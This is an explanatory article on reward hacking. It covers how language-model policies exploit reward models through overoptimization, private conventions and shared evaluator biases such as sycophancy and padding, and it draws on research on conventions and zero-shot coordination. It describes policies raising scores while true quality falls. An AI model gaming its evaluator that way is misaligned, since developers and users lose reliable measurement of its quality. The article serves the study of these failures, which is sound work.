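# Arbitrary conventions and systematic evaluator biases: what a language model exploits when it games its reward model

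## How a language model is trained against a reward model, and how it games one

Reward hacking means raising an evaluator's score without improving the quality the designers want, or while lowering it. That quality is called the true reward, and the evaluator's score only approximates it. An evaluator is whatever scores a language model's responses. It can be a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response.

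Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, asked a policy the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water, drew many responses, and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. Out of ten responses, the winner was "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it was a sentence describing a tornado as "a swirling cloud of swirling air", which doesn't answer the riddle. The small model's score for the winner rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored the same two responses 0.48 and −0.34. Results for single questions are noisier than averages, and in this case the larger model's score did not keep falling. Out of 30,000 responses, the winner was a description of a pothole, which the larger model scored slightly above "A sponge". Most people would still choose the sponge, so the larger model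 is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

The tornado may have scored well because the search found something like a private convention, an arbitrary pairing of response and score that scores well with this reward model and no other. Or the reward model may have made an error that many evaluators make because their builders used similar data and methods, in which case the tornado would have scored well with most of them. We can't tell from the riddle which explanation is right, since it involves only one small reward model and one stand-in. The difference matters in practice because a second evaluator immediately exposes a private convention but doesn't help against an error it shares.

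### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a typical pair. A user asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers the second, which is more up to date, longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences decided the choice, so the reward model has to infer that from many such pairs.

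The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is then the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer one response to the other. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang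 and colleagues, 2020) does this by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{preferred}) - r(x,\text{other}))$, where $r$ is the score of a response to the input $x$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score doesn't change any predicted choice, so a score of 0.90 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Gao and colleagues set zero at the average score of their initial policy's responses. A fitted reward model can also score any text, including text unlike anything the annotators compared.

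### Two ways of raising the score

The simpler way is best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the top one without changing any weights. The riddle is an example of this, and raising $n$ makes the search more extensive.

The other way is reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

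$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the current one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the responses that $\pi$ produces, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The penalty has two jobs in their account. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

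Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, and the usual formula for the KL divergence from the original distribution is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 1.4 nats for $n = 10$, 3.6 for $n = 100$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same gain in score, so KL tracks the amount of optimization within one method but is a poor measure for comparing methods.

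The best policy under the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a prompt has three possible responses, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting policy produces them 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious component, which is large enough to give the rare third response the highest score. The reward still looks informative on what the starting policy normally produces, since it ranks the first response above the second. As $\beta$ decreases, probability at first moves mainly from the second response to the first, and average quality rises from its initial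 0.74. As $\beta$ decreases further, the exponential factor outweighs the third response's small starting probability, and in the limit the policy produces only that response, with a quality of 0.4.

### When a reward model can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. They call the score under optimization the proxy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that moving from the first to the second raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. With $J$ for a policy's expected reward, the proxy is hackable when some pair $\pi, \pi'$ satisfies

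$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy (1 against 0) but lower under the true reward (1 against 2), so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is also incomplete, but no set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy and lower under the true reward.

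The robot's incomplete proxy is safe only because the robot has a short list of fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can assign probabilities freely, as a language model does, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. A reward model fitted to a finite set of human choices will practically never meet that standard.

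Nearly all reward models are "hackable" in this sense, so the label does not separate good ones from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable reward model will not necessarily be hacked, because training may never reach the policies on which the proxy and true reward disagree. Which disagreements a reward model has, and which of them training reaches, have to be determined empirically.

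### The overoptimization curves

Evidence that training finds exploitable flaws in a reward model goes back at least to 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizing policies against one reward model, under penalties of different strengths, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labellers preferred the summaries less often even as the reward model predicted they would prefer them more, until its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

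Human labels are too expensive for mapping such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against a small model only and scored the result with both models. As optimization continues, the small model's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The stretch after the peak is called overoptimization.

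With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted these two forms:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$, a fitted constant unrelated to the penalty strength above, governs the later loss. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and fell more gently. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit the data up to $n = 60{,}000$. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It acted much like stopping the training early, though the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

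Gao and colleagues infer that independent, normally distributed noise in the score cannot explain the decline in true reward. With such noise, part of each gain in score would be illusory (half of it, if the noise and the true reward have equal variance), but a higher score would still mean a higher true reward on average. Other kinds of error need not cause a decline either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the trivial example of a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n under it does no harm. Whether the true reward declines depends on how the error relates to the responses that optimization favours.

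Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a written list of criteria. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then declined, while the training-side score kept rising to 72 per cent.

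Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the divergence grow much beyond $\log M$ therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40 per cent. Their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, support the slow growth. The exact form is less certain, because plain $\log M$ fits about as well for the smallest reward models, and because they tested it only by reweighting or selecting samples from a fixed policy, without training a new one.

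### Overfitting and overoptimization

In the caption to the 2020 curve, optimization "eventually overfits", and people still use the word loosely for reward hacking in general. Ordinary overfitting is a separate failure, in which a model has fitted accidents of its training examples and does worse on new examples from the same source. Researchers can easily check a reward model for this by setting aside some comparisons (a tenth, in the 2022 experiments) and measuring how well the model predicts them.

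Overoptimization is a reward model's failure on the responses that training produces, and it can occur even when the reward model does well on held-out comparisons. In the three-response example, suppose annotators compare pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy and always choose the better one. The third response is so rare that about 92 per cent of these pairs consist of the first and second responses, and the reward model ranks all of those correctly. Its held-out accuracy is about 92 per cent, but the policy that maximizes its score produces the worst response every time.

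Lambert draws the same distinction in *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training and concludes that overoptimization is a problem of measurement, not generalization. That seems right for the policy, which has become better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones. The conclusion fits the reward model less well, because the reward model fails to generalize to responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline in their curves to come from responses drifting outside the reward model's training range, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. A held-out set from the same source as the training data would not reveal this failure.

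A third sense of overfitting underlies the comparison with private conventions. In this sense, the reward model itself is the sample, one draw from the many reward models that the same procedure could have produced with other comparisons or another random starting point. A policy has overfitted to its evaluator if its gains depend on peculiarities of that draw and vanish when another draw scores its outputs. A gold score that rises and then falls doesn't show whether this has happened, because it would also fall if every one of those reward models gave the tornado 0.90.

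## What makes a convention arbitrary

Whether the tornado answer was a private convention depends on what counts as a convention. The standard philosophical account comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), and the paper *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. In the stock example, two drivers who meet on a road need to keep to the same side, and which side they choose matters much less. In the simplest model, each driver chooses left or right, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

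### Lewis's definition

Lewis defines a convention for a population, a situation that keeps recurring, and a regularity $R$ in how people behave in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his five clauses, given here with keeping to the right as $R$:

1. Everyone conforms to $R$. All drivers keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Drivers take blind bends on the assumption that oncoming traffic is keeping right.
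3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. All drivers rank the combinations without collisions above those with them.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. When the others keep right, each driver wants to keep right too, and wants any last exception to do the same.
5. There is an incompatible regularity $R'$ that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it. If nearly all drivers kept left, each would want everyone to keep left.

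Lewis adds that all this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Clause 4 is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. It also requires that people want the others to conform. Clause 5 makes the convention arbitrary by requiring an alternative that would also work if enough people adopted it. Breathing is not a convention, even though everyone does it and expects others to, because it has no such alternative.

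Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another for the same purpose with similar effort. Burge's version is easier to apply to trained game-playing agents than Lewis's, since it doesn't require them to know of any alternatives.

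### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that the alternatives would work equally well, that the best choice depends on what others do, or that an outsider could not have predicted it. The choice of which side of the road to drive on more or less fits all three, so it's easy to treat them as one.

Equal payoffs and a need to coordinate don't always occur together. Someone choosing between two identical tins of soup faces equal payoffs but has nothing to coordinate, because nobody else's choice matters. Two people whose phone call has dropped do have to coordinate, since they can talk only if exactly one of them calls back. But each person does better if the other calls, because the caller pays for the call.

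Thomas Schelling's work on focal points shows that a choice can be predictable even when it is no better in itself than the alternatives. He asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Many other meeting places are just as good, and going to the station is useful only if the friend does too, but anyone who knows the city could have guessed the answer.

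Payoffs alone can't explain this success. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to derive the choice between equilibria from the structure of a game and the rationality of its players. When two people are deciding between two equally good restaurants, under their theory, each chooses at random, so the two meet only half the time. Schelling's respondents used shared knowledge that is not in the payoff table. Researchers dispute how far focal points explain real conventions, and Brian Skyrms argues from evolutionary models that chance often determines which signalling convention a population adopts. Either way, whether an outsider can predict a choice depends on what the outsider knows. Evaluators built from similar data might likewise share a preference that the task does not require.

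Several philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. *Measuring Conventionality* (2021) proposes an information-theoretic measure of how far a solution could have been otherwise, and *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness* (Gasparri 2024) describes a growing consensus that conventions can be more or less natural. For example, if separate societies ended up driving on the left or right equally often, the Shannon entropy of the outcome would be 1 bit. If nine in ten ended up on the right, it would be about 0.47 bits, and the choice of side would be less arbitrary, even if both sides were equally safe.

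### Self-play and the lever game

In self-play, agents learn by playing with copies of themselves. *Convention for One* describes a human analogue. Kate sometimes takes a pill in the night and can't remember in the morning whether she did, so she starts tipping over the bottle when she takes one, as a signal to herself. A tipped bottle could just as easily have meant that she hadn't taken a pill. The signal works because the earlier and later Kate share the convention. A nurse who didn't know it couldn't tell from the bottle whether Kate had taken a pill.

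Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether they still work together. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that succeed in such pairings without practising together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, pose it as a problem for independent designers who can agree in advance on a training method, but not on the particular strategies that training will produce.

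In the simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Both receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. They have no way to tell the levers apart, so they can only pull at random, and each scores 0.1 points on average.

Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1.0. Self-play ends with both copies pulling the same 1.0 lever, because 1.0 is the highest reward available. But nothing makes separate runs settle on the same lever. Two agents from different runs match with probability 1/9, so their expected reward is about 0.11. If both had pulled the 0.9 lever, they would have received 0.9, about eight times as much.

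The strangers could also mix, pulling the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise a random 1.0 lever. Their expected payoff would be

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9},$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The odd lever would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.12, because its advantage is that there is only one of it. Self-play would never choose it, since a pair that trains together can always do better with a 1.0 lever.

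The 0.9 lever is best only with a partner who reasons the same way, and it earns no reward with a self-play partner. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where they note that an agent trained to do as well as possible with a population of self-play agents would learn to randomize among the 1.0 levers. So whether the 0.9 lever is the best choice still depends on what others do, but an outsider could predict that choice because the lever's reward differs from the rest.

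### Task symmetries and Other-Play

The nine 1.0 levers are interchangeable in a sense that mathematics can state exactly. In a cooperative game with hidden information, the game is in some state $s$, each agent $i$ receives an observation $o$, the agents take a joint action $a$, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ and pays everyone the same amount $u$. Let $P$ be the probability of each new state and $O$ the probability of each observation. A task symmetry $\phi$ is a one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves all of these unchanged:

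$$\begin{aligned} P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a)) &= P(s'\mid s,a),\\ u(\phi(s),\phi(a),\phi(s')) &= u(s,a,s'),\\ O(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a),i) &= O(o\mid s,a,i). \end{aligned}$$

In the lever game, each of the 362,880 ways to order the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, as long as the 0.9 lever stays in place. For a robot in a room with its goal in the middle, mirroring the room left to right is a symmetry if the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped. Swapping left and right for all drivers is also a symmetry, at least in the simple model.

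A symmetry also relabels a policy, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions. If the original policy takes an action in some situation, the relabelled policy takes the relabelled action in the relabelled situation. If $\pi$ always pulls lever 3 and $\phi$ exchanges levers 3 and 7, then $\phi(\pi)$ always pulls lever 7.

With $J$ for expected payoff, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ for the two partners' policies, and $\Phi$ for the set of symmetries, the two training objectives are

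$$\text{Self-play: } \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi^1,\pi^2) \qquad\qquad \text{Other-Play: } \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\, J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)).$$

Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, which trains an agent with a partner whose policy has been randomly relabelled. If both agents learn to pull lever 3, the relabelling moves the partner to a random 1.0 lever, and the average payoff drops to 0.11. If both learn to pull the 0.9 lever, the relabelling doesn't change their choice, and they still earn 0.9. In practice, programmers give each agent its own randomly relabelled view of the game at the start of every episode, then run an ordinary learning algorithm. In the lever game, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with partners from other runs.

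The reason this works in general is that relabelling both partners in the same way changes nothing. One can therefore apply a second random relabelling to the pair without affecting the average payoff. The partners then end up with two independent random relabellings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

The right-hand side is the expected payoff when two strangers each choose at random among the symmetric versions of a strategy. Under Other-Play, a policy therefore gains nothing by picking one of several interchangeable options, and training favours strategies that don't need such a choice. Whether a similar average over evaluators would help against reward hacking is a question about remedies.

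### What happened in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see one another's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell a partner the colour or rank of some cards, and they score up to 25 points by playing each of the five colours in order. Agents can also agree on hidden meanings for hints, so many private conventions are possible. Relabelling the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used those relabellings as their symmetries.

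They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game, and trained twelve agents in each of four ways. The auxiliary task in the table is to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
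| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and don't reflect the differences in cross-play. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

Colour symmetry explains only part of the gap. The auxiliary task raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did, although it doesn't explicitly address symmetry. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is private, but reshuffling the colours leaves it intact, so Other-Play does not discourage it. The agents within each group differed in network architecture as well as random seed, which probably made cross-play harder.

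Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Good cross-play scores within one training method are therefore weak evidence of compatibility with people. Agents trained by the same method can share habits that outsiders lack, and cross-play among those agents can't reveal them.

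Self-play agents still fail with unfamiliar partners in recent experiments. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a task in which four agents must reach four different goals. Agents trained with a standard self-play method scored 990.0 with their own partners and 77.4 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and agents from separate runs had learned incompatible assignments. The paper's own method penalizes training partners for entering certain states, which pushes the partners into a wider range of strategies. An agent trained with those partners scored 982.0 in self-play and 957.2 in cross-play.

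### When symmetry does not settle the choice

Hu and colleagues assume that Other-Play has a single best policy, or at least that its best policies are compatible. Treutlein and colleagues formalized the setting to test this. In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives the same task under different random labels, trains agents on it with a chosen algorithm, and contributes one agent to a team. An isomorphism is a relabelling that turns one version of the task into another. A task symmetry is an isomorphism from a task to itself, and under their definition it can also swap the players.

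Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, two agents each pull a lever, and they gain a point if they match and lose one if they don't. Before the second round, each sees what the other pulled in the first. Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so both agents choose at random. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching.

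After matching in the first round, repeating the choice and switching levers are both optimal under Other-Play, with an expected total of 0.5 points. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after a match, so their expected total is −0.5. Relabelling the levers can't reveal this problem, because an agent that repeats its choice still does so when the levers have new names. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for basic Other-Play in Hanabi may have a similar cause.

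Treutlein and colleagues repair Other-Play by having every designer apply the same tie-breaking function to the best policies. In their experiments, this function is a randomly initialized neural network with a fixed seed. It assigns each policy a number, and the designers keep the policy with the highest number. They prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem, but argue that this result counts against their formalization of the problem. A shared random seed is also an arbitrary convention, so the designers have only moved the arbitrary choice from the lever to the seed. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer to let designers share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, though they concede that the boundary is vague. A common preference for simple strategies might still favour repeating over switching, much as familiarity with New York favours Grand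 Central as a meeting place.

Removing arbitrary choices may also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two agents must choose the same card out of five. Other-Play stops them from always choosing green, but gives them no other way to choose. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner's attention is directed, so that the pair can settle on a card during the game. This method had the best cross-play scores in all three test environments. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead train an agent to adapt to its partner's convention. They use symmetries to vary the conventions of its training partners, and report improvements of up to 17 per cent in Hanabi with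 unfamiliar partners. Both approaches work only if the partners can observe each other before the decisive choice.

Other-Play also needs a list of the task's symmetries, which may be unknown in a large task. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) search for a broader class of relabellings, those that turn the best-scoring self-play policies into others that score equally well. In one of their examples, matching on action 0 earns a point immediately, while matching on action 1 earns nothing at first but leads to a different state and the same total. Swapping the two actions is not a task symmetry, because it changes when the agents receive the point, but agents can still settle on incompatible actions, as they can with two identical levers.

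Choosing relabellings involves a trade-off. With none, Other-Play reduces to self-play. If every possible transformation of policies is allowed, the agent learns to play with a random partner, and most random partners are bad. Muglich and colleagues learn their relabellings from the returns of trained policies, without being given the game's symmetries or dynamics. They report that independently trained agents coordinate better with these relabellings than with exact task symmetries.

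*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies a method that doesn't use a list of relabellings and instead gives agents a bonus for keeping their actions random. Intuitively, the bonus pushes interchangeable options towards equal probability, and only a real difference in payoff makes one more likely than another. The paper proves that with a large enough bonus, an idealized form of training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the task's symmetries. In experiments, stronger bonuses had a large effect on cross-play and gave the best Hanabi scores to date between agents that differed only in random seed. Randomness lowers the self-play score, but having the trained agents always take their most probable action often recovers the loss. The paper also includes tasks where the method can't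 find the best symmetric policy.

### Conventions of unequal payoff

Lewis's definition is hardest to apply when the alternatives are not equally good. In Rousseau's stag hunt, two hunters receive 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hares receives 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone receives nothing. Seumas Miller points out that hunting hares fails clause 5 as an alternative, since a hare hunter doesn't care whether the other joins in. Hunting stag is therefore not a convention under Lewis's definition either, which Miller finds counterintuitive. He concludes that a convention needs no conventional alternative, but without that requirement the definition no longer explains why conventions are arbitrary.

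Clause 3 is a problem when the parties prefer different alternatives. Suppose two friends want to dine together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other restaurant, and 0 if they don't meet. If they follow a coin toss that both can see, each gets 1.5 on average, compared with two-thirds if each randomizes separately in the best way available. Following the coin looks like a convention, although their preferences differ. *Convention for One* notes that many researchers in Lewis's tradition already study conventions under partial conflict.

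Lewis's definition is very permissive in the lever game, where the players' preferences agree. Once everyone pulls the 0.9 lever, doing so satisfies all five clauses. Pulling an odd lever that paid 0.12 would also satisfy them, since Lewis sets no limit on how much worse a convention may be than its alternatives. Requiring the alternatives to be about equally good excludes the 0.12 lever but does not specify how large a difference is too large.

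A small difference in reward can also settle the choice completely. If one lever gave a reward of 1.1 and the other nine gave 1.0, every successful run of self-play would end at the 1.1 lever. Agents from separate runs would then coordinate perfectly, so cross-play would show no sign of arbitrariness. Pulling that lever would still be a convention in Lewis's sense, because it is rewarded only if the partner does the same, and any other lever would have worked almost as well.

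## What makes an evaluator's error systematic, and how training amplifies it

Separately trained evaluators can make similar errors, much as separate self-play runs would all settle on the 1.1 lever. Suppose three teams each train a reward model and use it to score the same two answers, one short and one padded. The designers value the short answer at 1.0 and the padded one at 0.8, since padding wastes the reader's time. The models give the short answer 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the padded one 1.4, 1.1 and 1.4. Their errors on the short answer average to zero, but they overrate the padded answer by 0.5 on average, and all three rank it first.

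### Three parts of a score

Write $r_m(x,y)$ for the score that evaluator $m$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(x,y)$ for the true reward. Then

$$r_m(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x,y) + \epsilon_m(x,y).$$

The shared error $c$ is the average error over some population of evaluators. The evaluator-specific error $\epsilon_m$ is evaluator $m$'s error minus $c$, so it averages to zero over that population. For the padded answer, $c$ is 0.5 and the specific errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1.

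Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use essentially this decomposition, with two preparations. They put all the scores on a common scale, and they separate out any constant that an evaluator adds to every response to a prompt, because such a constant can't change which response wins. If the shared and specific errors are independent, and each evaluator's specific error has the same variance, then for a panel of $J$ evaluators

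$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the panel's mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon).$$

Here disagreement is the average squared distance of the evaluators' scores from the panel's mean. It depends only on each evaluator's specific errors, so a panel can agree closely while all its members are wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these failures involved wrongly answering "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of the items.

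A shared error with a direction like this is a systematic bias. More exactly, an evaluator population has a systematic bias for a feature $f$ of the response if the average shared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\mid f(x,y)=t\big],$$

moves in one direction as $t$ increases. For a feature that is either present or absent, the size of the bias is the difference between the two averages. The average is over a stated distribution of responses, usually the starting policy's. Since $c$ excludes the true reward, a higher score for long answers that really are more useful isn't a bias, and only the excess counts. A shared error can also lack any such pattern, for example if every reward model overrated the tornado answer but scored other strange answers correctly.

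The scores alone can't reveal the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function of the response to $q$ and subtracting the same function from every evaluator's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. So if three models all score long answers higher, their scores are equally consistent with a shared bias and with long answers being better. Telling these apart requires an outside standard of quality. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the standard share the judges' biases, the answer will be wrong without any visible sign.

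### Shared by which evaluators?

Whether an error counts as shared depends on which evaluators are compared. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built on a pretrained model from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement ("success", "skills") higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships ("love", "friends") lower. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma-based model's top answers were variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model's were variants of "Freedom".

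Neither answer is obviously a mistake, but the same arithmetic applies. In a population of Llama-based reward models, the leaning towards "Freedom" is part of the shared term. In a population drawn equally from both families, the opposite leaning cancels much of it, and that part moves into the specific term. Adding human evaluators would change the split again. The self-play Hanabi bot's results likewise depended on the choice of partners.

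### Why flattery is not an interchangeable lever

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example of two responses that no task symmetry could exchange. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes. One response says they are basically right, and the other corrects them. Swapping the two changes the true reward, because only the correction is accurate. The difference between a long response and a short one is smaller, but padding wastes the reader's time and cutting can remove something they needed. In both cases the alternatives are not equally good, so the evaluator's preference between them is not a convention.

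Other features are more like the nine identical levers. Suppose an answer can begin with "Certainly" or "Of course", and the designers don't care which. Suppose too that the procedure for building reward models is as likely to produce one that favours "Certainly" by a given amount as one that favours "Of course" by that amount. Then the two openings have the same average score over all the models, so the shared error is the same for both. Any preference in a single reward model is part of its specific error, and a policy that learned to begin every answer with "Certainly" would have learned something very like a private convention.

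Evaluators share a preference between equally good options only if something in how they were made favors one of them. For example, if most annotators find "Certainly" warmer than an equally good opening, most reward models will favor it too. An outsider who knows the annotators could predict this, much as Schelling's respondents could predict that others would choose Grand Central.

### Where the imbalance comes from

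Annotators may reward a feature that the designers don't want. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of the loss of variety after preference training to annotators' systematic preference for familiar text. Citing this work, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the preference persists when the responses are equally correct, so even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Collecting more comparisons from the same kind of annotator doesn't remove this error, because the reward model represents their preferences accurately.

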